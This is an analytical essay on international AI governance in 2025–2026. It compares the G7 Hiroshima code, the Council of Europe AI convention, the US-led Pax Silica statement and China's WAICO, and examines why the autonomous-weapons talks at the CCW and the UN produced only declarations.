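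Thirteen companies had promised to take part by the launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Seven were Japanese, including Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank, and six were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. None came from the other five G7 countries, so France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere were absent, as were the American companies Meta and xAI.

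The OECD published reports from 19 organisations in April 2025, as it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and had 25 to analyse by September. Advisory firms, research bodies and educational institutions filled in the form, as well as developers of advanced AI.

The analysis found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) cites as examples adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and AI tools that help with this work. The headline's "growing" is hard to justify because these were the first reports, with no earlier round for comparison. The companies also chose what to say about themselves. Several had just published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, or were about to, so part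 of what they told the OECD would have become public anyway.

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 2 June 2026 and asked for reports by 1 September for its next review (OECD, 2026). This second round could be more informative because outsiders could see which companies stopped reporting and, where companies answer similar questions again, which practices changed.

However, G7 leaders' support for the Hiroshima process has weakened. Tanner and colleagues point out that the texts the leaders adopted at Évian in June 2026 don't mention the process, even though ministers had updated its reporting framework only weeks earlier.

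### A treaty with wide exceptions

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It is the only one of the four texts that legally binds governments in how they deal with AI itself. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people a remedy when an AI system violates their rights, and assess and reduce risks. They must also consider whether to ban particular uses.

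All 46 members of the Council of Europe helped write the treaty, along with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Japan and Israel. Negotiators made two large concessions to keep them together.

The first was on private companies. The United States and some other non-European participants reportedly wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector, while the EU wanted it to cover business too. Under the compromise in Article 3, the treaty's principles apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's main chapters to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which.

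Three declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* show how much those choices can differ. Norway will apply the chapters to private companies, as will the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", without naming any. All three have met the duty to declare, so a government could sign, submit a one-sentence declaration like Ukraine's and change little for its companies.

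The second concession was that governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although they must still respect international law. The treaty excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exception may matter most for frontier AI, because a company training a dangerous model in its own data centre would largely escape the treaty until it released the model. Some of the worst risks, such as theft of the model or loss of control during testing, come before release.

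The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026. A Council of Europe leaflet says they include "all G7 members". That is right only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, which have not signed separately.

Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026, so it is not yet in force. It takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The US government signed under President Biden but is unlikely to ratify soon, given what Vice-President Vance said in Paris about regulation.

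The EU's ratification also changed less than it might seem to, because the EU was promising other governments what it had already written into law in the AI Act. It has since postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The convention couldn't have prevented this even if it had been in force, because it sets no deadline for parties to have such rules in place.

### An American partnership for growth

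The American text is officially titled "Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership", though the State Department also calls it the AI Opportunity Statement. The United States and 34 other countries signed it at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, and the State Department published the list of signatories on the second day, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The signatories include Japan, Australia and South Korea.

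The summit was part of Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative that the United States started with six allies in December 2025. Pax Silica has its own declaration, separate from the AI statement. By August 2026, 25 participants had signed the declaration and 35 had signed the AI statement, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is little more than a page long. Its three priorities are regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on supply chains, and private investment. The words "safety" and "risk" don't appear. The signatories mostly state intentions, saying that they "aim to", "plan to", "seek to", "endeavor to", "intend to" and "aspire to" do things. They use "will" for a promise only once, and a government could keep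 that promise by holding one conversation about exports, because it says only that they "will also explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning the chips, networks and models that make up an AI system.

Pax Silica itself has produced a more tangible result. Tanner and colleagues report that on 1 July the State Department offered funding for up to three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The plan is for a digital platform that would certify shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. The money comes from an existing American fund, and the AI statement did not require it.

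In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an article for the think tank ORF America, Bean lists the usual criticisms of the group: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still regards it as the best-placed group of its kind. That may be right for supply chains, where a few countries control each stage of production and can achieve a lot together. It is less clear what the group could do about AI models, because its members have only agreed to encourage them.

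### The letter telling countries to choose

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to all signatories of the AI statement. As quoted in the Taipei Times (2026) version of the story, the letter warns that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft doesn't mention China, but an unnamed American official told Reuters that countries could not "have it both ways".

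The draft letter was undated, and the State Department refused to comment on it. Soon afterwards, The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported that the letter was still unsent. There is no good evidence that Washington has sent it since, so it is best treated as a sign of what some officials wanted.

The letter would also go beyond the texts it relies on. It describes a signature on the Pax Silica declaration as "a commitment", but at least ten of the countries it addresses had signed only the AI statement. Neither text is binding, and the AI statement does not mention joining other groups. Washington would in effect be adding a condition after the signing, and any government could fairly object that it had never agreed to it.

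In response, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China firmly opposed attempts to divide countries into camps over AI and called for respect for each country's "digital sovereignty", according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join the Chinese organisation, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports. He probably did not expect the United States to accept, but the invitation lets China present itself as the side that excludes nobody.

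### China's organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters.

The Russian state agency RIA Novosti listed Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan among China's partners on the first day. No G7 or EU member signed, and neither did India. Nine more countries had joined by mid-August, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, bringing the total to 38.

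*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance. According to a Kazakh summary of the draft agreement, carried by Mail.ru, members are to develop common approaches to the governance, standards and safe development of AI, for civilian purposes only. The Russian business site Klerk.ru also lists coordinating national strategies, running joint research and training, and introducing AI in industry and medicine. None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect a developer, settle a dispute or impose a rule on a member.

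*The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that the organisation doesn't need authority to shape how countries use AI. That seems right, because a ministry that trains its engineers on Chinese courses, runs free Chinese models and copies a Chinese template for its technical standards will probably keep buying Chinese systems even if no treaty requires it to. At the Shanghai meeting, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year. The value of this offer depends on whether a place means a week of lectures or a degree.

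China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported, and three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia accepted it the same month. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the agreement's effective date, but the same date applies to the Russian decree accepting it, so the site may have confused the agreement with the decree.

The members have already met in Beijing. According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, Iran's delegates there proposed a department for AI ethics, asked for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, and condemned the American and Israeli use of AI in war. Providing that access would require China to spend money or give up chips that it needs at home, and the use of AI in war will be a difficult subject for an organisation limited to civilian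 AI.

### Why the Shanghai meeting ended in a chair's statement

The signing took place on the eve of the much larger World AI Conference and its High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, held from 17 to 20 July. China had promised to use the meeting to build consensus, but it ended with a chair's statement, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

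China didn't explain why it issued the statement alone, but the attendance and the content each suggest a reason. Officials, business leaders and scholars came from more than 100 countries and international organisations, so it was unclear who would have had the right to adopt or object to a text. The statement also calls for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power" in AI and for international trade rules that keep supply chains stable. Governments that had joined Pax Silica a few weeks earlier would have fought over both passages, and issuing the text alone let China keep them. The countries willing to put their names to a Chinese project had already signed the WAICO agreement.

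Some of the fifteen points deal with frontier AI more directly than the New Delhi declaration does. The statement warns of threats to power grids, banks and telecommunications, calls on leading companies to give their models "necessary guardrails", and asks for crisis and emergency mechanisms "on a global scale". These points are nearly always worded as things that "should" happen, and no government has accepted any of them.

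The statement's fifteen propositions are better read as China's own platform, although its use of "we" and "the Conference stressed" can make it look like an agreed text. Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University, treats the propositions as a new framework for global AI governance in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). They could become one if WAICO's members adopted them, which the members are now in a position to do.

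A few days later, on 24 July, an AI forum of APEC, which includes both the United States and China, issued a statement in Chengdu that rivals could endorse much more easily. It "encourages" members to put safety first, exchange good practice on infrastructure and support open-source models with strong safeguards, according to UDN's *APEC成都召開AI論壇 呼籲推動安全優先的人工智慧發展* (2026).

### Did smaller groups write firmer texts?

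The scores for WAICO are based on the official summaries of its agreement.

| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7: developers follow the code's 11 actions | 0 | 1 | 1 | Unknown; companies describe their own practice |
| G7: 13 companies report to the OECD | 1 | 1 | 1 | At least seven had reported by September 2025 |
| Council of Europe: public authorities respect the treaty's principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Not in force |
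| Council of Europe: governments "address" risks from other companies | 1 | 0 | 0 | Not in force |
| US-led statement: "explore opportunities" for joint exports | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nobody could say |
| WAICO: members set up the organisation | 2 | 1 | 0 | Partly done; first meeting held |
| Shanghai chair's statement: companies "should" add guardrails | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing to deliver |
| China: 5,000 training places in five years | 1 | 1 | 0 | Too early to tell |

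The largest negotiation, among 57 countries and the EU, produced the firmest duties on AI, while the seven G7 countries wrote only voluntary guidance, so the number of participants doesn't predict how binding an agreement will be. Agreement on values doesn't predict it well either. The signatories of the American statement were all enthusiastic about growth, but the statement contained few commitments because it was about leaving companies free.

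The organisers of the two binding texts, unlike those of the others, set out to make a treaty. The Council of Europe has written more than 200 treaties and has the staff and procedures to do so. China wanted an organisation with legal standing, which needs a founding agreement. Both texts score 2 for obligation, but they impose very different burdens. WAICO's members seem to have bound themselves mainly to belong to WAICO, while the convention's parties would have duties towards people affected by AI.

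The delegation scores are more surprising, because the voluntary G7 code scores higher than the binding convention. The code gets a 1 because the OECD collects and analyses the reports, while the convention gets a 0 because its parties will report to a conference made up of themselves. That conference may turn out to be demanding, but for now outsiders can learn more about what Anthropic or NTT claims to do from the OECD's website than they can about what any government does from the treaty.

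### From small group to wide agreement, or to rival blocs

The usual defence of small groups is that a few governments can write a text in a year or two that 193 could not, show that it works and then let others join. The Council of Europe did this with its 2001 convention on cybercrime, which needed five ratifications to enter into force, as the AI convention does. The cybercrime convention now has about 80 parties on several continents, and many other countries have used it as a model for their own laws. The AI convention will also be open to countries worldwide once it is in force. The G7 has gathered a "Friends Group" of about fifty countries around the Hiroshima process, and WAICO gained nine members in a month.

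The cybercrime convention is also a warning. It was a success by most measures, but China and Russia, two of the countries whose hackers worried its members most, never joined. Russia objected to rules written in Strasbourg and promoted a rival treaty at the UN, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024.

The AI convention is also being ratified more slowly than the cybercrime convention, which collected its five ratifications in about two years and four months. The AI convention will reach that age in January 2027, and the EU's is still the only ratification on record.

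The argument against small groups is that they become rival blocs. The United States and China each offer chips, models, training and finance as a package, so a country that accepts one part finds it easier to accept the rest. If the two groups then write different technical standards, a test result or incident report from one may be of little use to the other. Li Yong, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by The Next Web, accuses Washington of "drawing a digital curtain". But China also gains when other countries depend on its technology, however open its group's membership is.

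American officials have a reasonable case for exclusivity on some matters. Pax Silica's members discuss export controls and investment screening, and a government that shares information about them wants to know who else will see it. The case is much weaker for the AI statement, which contains no secrets, and for safety, where the United States and China would each benefit if the other's partners tested their models well.

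So far the groups overlap more than the draft letter would allow. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, and in August Reuters found no other country that did. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the WAICO agreement. Kenya is a founding member of WAICO and of the international network of AI safety institutes, and it was a guest at the G7 summit in Évian. Countries like these could carry a definition or a testing method from one group to another, provided neither side makes them leave.

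Expanding these groups also has limits, because each has grown mostly by adding countries that build no frontier models. WAICO could double in size without adding an American developer, and Pax Silica without adding a Chinese one. The cybercrime convention was useful without China and Russia because its members could still help each other catch criminals, but a limit on frontier models would achieve much less if the United States or China stayed outside it.

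## Why most processes ended in declarations

The smaller groups show that neither the number of participants nor their shared values predicts how firm a text will be. Diplomats, researchers and campaigners have suggested at least seven other reasons why talks on AI so rarely oblige a government to do anything. Each leads us to expect something different, so we can test it against what happened.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
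|---|---|
| Consensus lets one state block a decision | Firmer texts where a majority can vote |
| Governments compete for strategic advantage | Leading states resist limits; texts among friends are firmer |
| Governments disagree about which risks matter | Firm rules wherever they agree on a danger |
| Nobody can verify compliance | Firm promises only about things that others can observe |
| Private firms control the technology | Firmer rules where governments control it themselves |
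| New governments drop old positions | Firm texts before an election, retreat after it |
| Hosts need a text that everyone can sign | Weak texts at summits, with more names on the weaker ones |

### One subject under two rules

Autonomous weapons are the best test of the consensus rule because governments have discussed them for years both in a forum where any state can block a decision and in one where a majority can outvote objectors.

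After a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot still chooses each target is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum with the veto, is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members started discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding its legal nature in advance, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

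The UN General Assembly is the forum that votes, and it has considered a resolution on the subject every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally confirms the result in December. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour |
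| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – |

The committee's 2023 count is from the United Nations, and its 2024 and 2025 counts are from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The 2026 count is from the Mexican newspaper Excélsior (*Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*). The full Assembly's 2023 count is from a forum post (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*), and its later counts are from the United Nations (*Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

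The majority has been large and fairly stable. In October 2026, only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

But the resolution the majority voted for, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), sets no new limit on any weapon. It calls on the CCW's members to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". No state has a veto in the Assembly, but it sent the work back to the CCW, where every member has one. In 2026 the committee went further and called for negotiations, but it can't open them in the CCW.

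### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ran past its scheduled last day into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November.

Supporters of a treaty came to the talks with some momentum. The expert group had reached consensus on elements of an instrument but left its legal nature open. More than 70 states accepted those elements as a basis for negotiation. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States wanted to move much more slowly. In early October it had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, Excélsior reported.

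*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the mandate through successive drafts. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his interpretation is partisan, but his record of the wording is unusually detailed.

| When | Proposal on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
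| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

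Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text uses neither. Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence that a veto changed a text. Russia had also blocked the agenda on the first day. Procedural disputes kept the members from reviewing how well they were applying the convention. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this "very unfortunate" in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

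Russia wasn't the only obstacle. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's reporting, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the developers of AI weapons that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also describes European and NATO states as open to a new protocol, so it is hard to say how firmly each listed country resisted. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for a statement everyone could accept.

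The final mandate is a small step forward from 2023. The experts could previously only formulate elements of an instrument, but now they may write one. They have two years and can recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). On the scale used for other texts, the decision scores 1 for obligation, 1 for precision and 0 for delegation, which is just enough to make it a working commitment. But any member can still block the result in 2028.

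### What voting did not secure

If the consensus rule were the main obstacle, we would expect the majority to have gone around it, as a majority did in the UN General Assembly with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty in March 2013. Five days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to three.

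Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have had a similar majority since 2023 but haven't used it to open treaty negotiations, and their votes have not limited any weapon. The votes did secure a report by the Secretary-General, talks in New York in 2025 that were open to all states, and a public record of who objects. Russia voted against every year, and the United States, which was not among the opponents in 2024, joined them in 2025.

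Supporters of a firmer text on autonomous weapons probably hesitate to abandon consensus because they want the main military powers to join. A majority of states wrote a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, and it had 74 parties by October 2025, according to the United Nations, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Abandoning consensus would give the majority a firmer text on autonomous weapons, but several of the countries that build them would probably refuse to join.

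The consensus rule explains why the CCW's mandate uses the word "elaborate", but not why there are still no rules. It explains even less about the AI summits, because no government could block the Paris or New Delhi texts. Each government only chose whether to endorse them, and the texts were still declaratory.

### The military AI summits

Governments have also discussed military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. These cover its use in general, not just in weapons, and each government can choose whether to endorse the final text.

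About 60 countries endorsed the text in The Hague in February 2023, and about 60 endorsed the one in Seoul in September 2024. At A Coruña in Spain, on 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The United States endorsed the first two texts but not the third. Reuters now says that China endorsed none of the three, but its 2023 coverage named China among the countries that backed the text in The Hague.

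The A Coruña text contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". The text is non-binding, but Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised the process, said some governments were still uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

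This is the reverse of what happened in New Delhi, where a vaguer text attracted more signatories. Together, the two cases suggest that governments see detail as a drawback even when it is unenforceable. But delegates at A Coruña also cited tension between the United States and its European allies, which had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. A drop at one summit isn't enough to show which reason mattered more.

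### Rivalry, and how soon a rival would notice

At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". Each would prefer that everyone show restraint, but fears being the only one to do so.

A standard model from game theory shows what it would take for two rivals to keep a limit on AI. Suppose each gets *R* a year while both comply and *P* a year once both are racing. A country that cheats in secret gets a higher amount, *T*, for the *k* years until its rival notices and abandons the deal, and *P* from then on. If each country values next year's benefit at a fraction *δ* of this year's, complying pays only if

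δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With invented values of 5 for *T*, 3 for *R* and 1 for *P*, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the rival notices cheating after one year, the deal holds as long as *δ* is at least 0.5. If the rival takes four years to notice, *δ* must be at least 0.84, so both countries must care much more about the future. If nobody ever notices, cheating is always the better choice. Stronger rivalry raises *T*, and weaker verification raises *k*. Either can make the deal fail, and an outsider who sees only that there is no deal can't tell which was the cause.

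The Assembly's votes on military AI are consistent with the rivalry explanation. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution demanding "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, by 118 votes to nine with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia, among the governments with the most at stake, voted against it. The first three had already declared that humans would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the resolution, which other governments drafted, covers more than that decision, which may be why they objected.

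Rivalry alone can't explain why most processes ended in declarations, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed binding agreements on nuclear testing in 1963 and on strategic weapons in 1972. It also doesn't explain why the American AI Opportunity statement, which only willing partners signed, commits them to so little. Competition can even encourage binding texts, since it gave China a reason to found WAICO.

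### What outsiders can check

If verification is the problem, we would expect governments to make firm promises only about things that others can see. Most of the working commitments in AI diplomacy so far fit this pattern, since they are to hold a meeting, publish a framework or set up a body. But these promises also require the least sacrifice, which could equally explain why governments made them. A promise that was both demanding and easy to observe, such as a cap on the size of data centres, would help separate the two explanations, but none of the summit, UN or bilateral texts contains one.

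Research from 2025 suggests that governments could check more than they have tried to:

- **Data centres** are the easiest to find. The largest ones need enormous amounts of power and cooling, and much of that equipment is visible from above. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the capacity of large sites based on satellite images and building permits. This shows roughly how much computing a site could do, but not what it is doing.
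- **Chips** are easy to count when they leave the factory, because so few companies make the advanced ones, but harder to follow afterwards. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers had brought somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range shows how poor the records are. Chips could report their approximate location, but someone who controls a chip has time to tamper with it.
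- **Training runs** are the hardest of the three. An inspector would have to tell a forbidden run from ordinary commercial work without learning the developer's secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report for the RAND Corporation by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, proposes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development and use. These include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for employees who report violations. Together, the methods are meant to force anyone who cheats to defeat several of them at once. The report warns, however, that much of the technology doesn't yet exist or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it.

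Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford were somewhat more optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they concluded that governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, though verifying some would require substantial investment.

These methods work best for projects that use thousands of chips. They would miss a small model or a stolen copy of a large one, and a developer that found a more efficient training method could reach a dangerous capability with fewer chips. Autonomous weapons are even harder to check, because software determines whether a drone needs human approval to attack, and its operators can change that software after an inspector leaves.

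Governments sometimes sign treaties they can't verify. The 1972 convention against biological weapons is binding but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. Poor verification may therefore better explain why governments break firm promises than why they don't make them, though it could still discourage governments that remember such cases from making new ones.

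### Firms, elections and hosts

Governments often point out that they don't control AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published on 10 November 2026, says that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". This is true, and it helps explain why the companies in Seoul could promise more than the governments did. But the EU and California have since imposed legal duties on some of the same companies.

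The weapons talks are also a problem for the explanation that private control was the main obstacle. Private firms build many of the weapons, but armed forces decide which ones to buy and how to use them. If the explanation were right, governments should have found it easier to agree on rules for their own armies, and they haven't.

Disagreement about risks explains what the summits discussed better than it explains how little they required. At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI could be catastrophic but made no practical commitment. In Geneva, members still argued about the remedy after the experts had agreed on elements. According to Antena 3, more than 100 states wanted a new law, while some others thought existing humanitarian law was enough.

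Elections explain who joins a text better than they explain how firm it is. In 2024, under President Biden, the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI. A year later, under President Trump, it voted against a similar one, saying the resolution risked starting down the "unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American withdrawal from the REAIM texts followed the same pattern. But the texts that Biden's government supported at Bletchley and in Seoul were already mostly declaratory.

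A country's vote can also change without a change of government. India voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in committee in 2023. In December 2025, under the same prime minister, it neither voted against a later resolution nor abstained. The later resolution left the work to the CCW, which may have made it easier for India to accept.

The explanation that hosts want an agreed text fits New Delhi very well. But Spain, the host at A Coruña, went ahead with a more detailed text even though most of the countries present did not sign. Others also want agreed texts. In Geneva, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. Afterwards, both Nakamitsu and the Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant achievement".

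### Which explanations survive

Private control of AI doesn't explain in general why most processes ended in declarations, because governments wrote equally weak texts about weapons that their own armies use. Disagreement about risks doesn't explain it either, because governments' texts were just as weak on dangers they had jointly recognised.

The consensus rule helps explain the outcome at the CCW, and probably that of the UN's 2025 resolution on the AI panel and dialogue, where negotiators weakened the text to avoid a vote. The host's wish for signatures helps explain the outcome of some of the summits. Both factors affect the wording late in the negotiations, after governments have largely decided how much they will accept.

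Rivalry and poor verification most plausibly explain why governments are willing to accept so little on frontier models and weapons. We can't separate their effects, for the reason given by the formula. We also can't separate rivalry from the change of government in Washington, because the United States is both the leading developer of frontier AI and the country whose position changed most. Washington has changed government only once since Bletchley, while competition over chips and models was intensifying. If a later American government signed firmer texts while its companies were still ahead, that would suggest the change of government had mattered more than rivalry, whereas a refusal by a government friendlier to international agreements would suggest the opposite.

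### What declarations are good for

A declaration may still be the most useful thing governments can agree on. It gives officials common terms for a problem, which makes the next negotiation easier. It also gives them permission to work on the problem, because a ministry will seldom pay for staff and travel on a subject its government hasn't endorsed. The AI safety institutes and the UN's scientific panel both grew out of texts that didn't require any government to restrain AI developers.

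The CCW's expert group shows how talks can build support. The Netherlands, as chair, developed a draft of the elements from 2024 and revised it after each round of comments. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 such countries. The draft was not binding, but it gave governments something specific to support, which a general call for rules could not have done.

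Declarations have also become law. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and in December it adopted a declaration of principles on outer space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 drew on both, and the United States and the Soviet Union joined it despite their rivalry. In December 2024, 167 states voted to reaffirm the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, while Russia and three others voted against. Similarly, governments began using a voluntary procedure in 1989 for informing countries that import dangerous chemicals, and made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998.

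But we can't use these cases to estimate how likely an AI declaration is to become law. Historians remember the declarations that led to treaties, and nobody keeps a good list of those that didn't.

Research on the UN Security Council offers another defence. Ian Johnstone, in *Security Council Deliberations* (2003), argues that debate there influences even powerful governments because they have to justify themselves in terms others will accept, usually legal ones. His main case is the Kosovo war of 1999, when NATO countries bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation but still defended the bombing there. By the same logic, a government that has publicly supported human control over weapons would lose some credibility if it abandoned the principle. Kosovo also shows the limits of this influence, since the bombing continued.

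Soft law, meaning texts that guide states without fully binding them, is also easier to revise, which helps because AI changes so fast. But *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack, 2010) warns that when powerful states disagree about who will gain from a rule, they may use a soft text to weaken a harder one or keep it from developing. The American proposal of October 2026 for a non-binding instrument after five years looks like an example, because most states already wanted a binding one sooner.

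### When talk takes the place of action

Critics of the Geneva result think the talks have become a substitute for rules. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Activists cited by Africanews say that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely. Governments will probably find it harder to ban such weapons once their armies depend on them.

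This criticism is convincing because continued talks give governments a reason not to start new ones elsewhere. The Assembly's 2025 resolution, for example, deferred to the CCW. History also suggests that an obvious failure can be more useful than a weak agreement. After the CCW's members adopted only modest limits on landmines in 1996, a group of governments wrote their own treaty outside the CCW and finished it the following year. They did the same for cluster munitions after CCW talks failed in 2006, and had a treaty by 2008.

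By contrast, the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum that works by consensus, agreed in 1995 on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on material for nuclear weapons but still hasn't produced one. The CCW's record is hardly better. Its members have adopted only one new protocol in 30 years, in 2003, and it deals mainly with clearing explosives left behind after a war. Antena 3 is therefore nearly right that they have adopted no new law regulating weapons in that time.

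Defenders of the CCW can answer that the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both the landmine and the cluster munitions treaties, and that in 2025 several members of the landmine treaty were reportedly planning to withdraw. Nakamitsu also stressed that the new mandate leaves the possibility of a binding instrument "still open". A treaty that included Russia would be worth more than one without it, though Russia may never agree to one.

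The critics have the better argument on autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries want rules, experts have already written much of the substance, and there are precedents for moving such negotiations to another forum. Two more years of talks could delay a treaty that many governments are ready to negotiate now.

The criticism that talks hold up a treaty is weaker for frontier AI. No comparable group of governments has a draft treaty ready, and a treaty without either the United States or China would cover hardly any of the leading developers. But talks can still make it easier for a government to put off regulating its own companies.

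## What an AI incident channel needs in order to work

The United States and China promised to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents. Nearly two months later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

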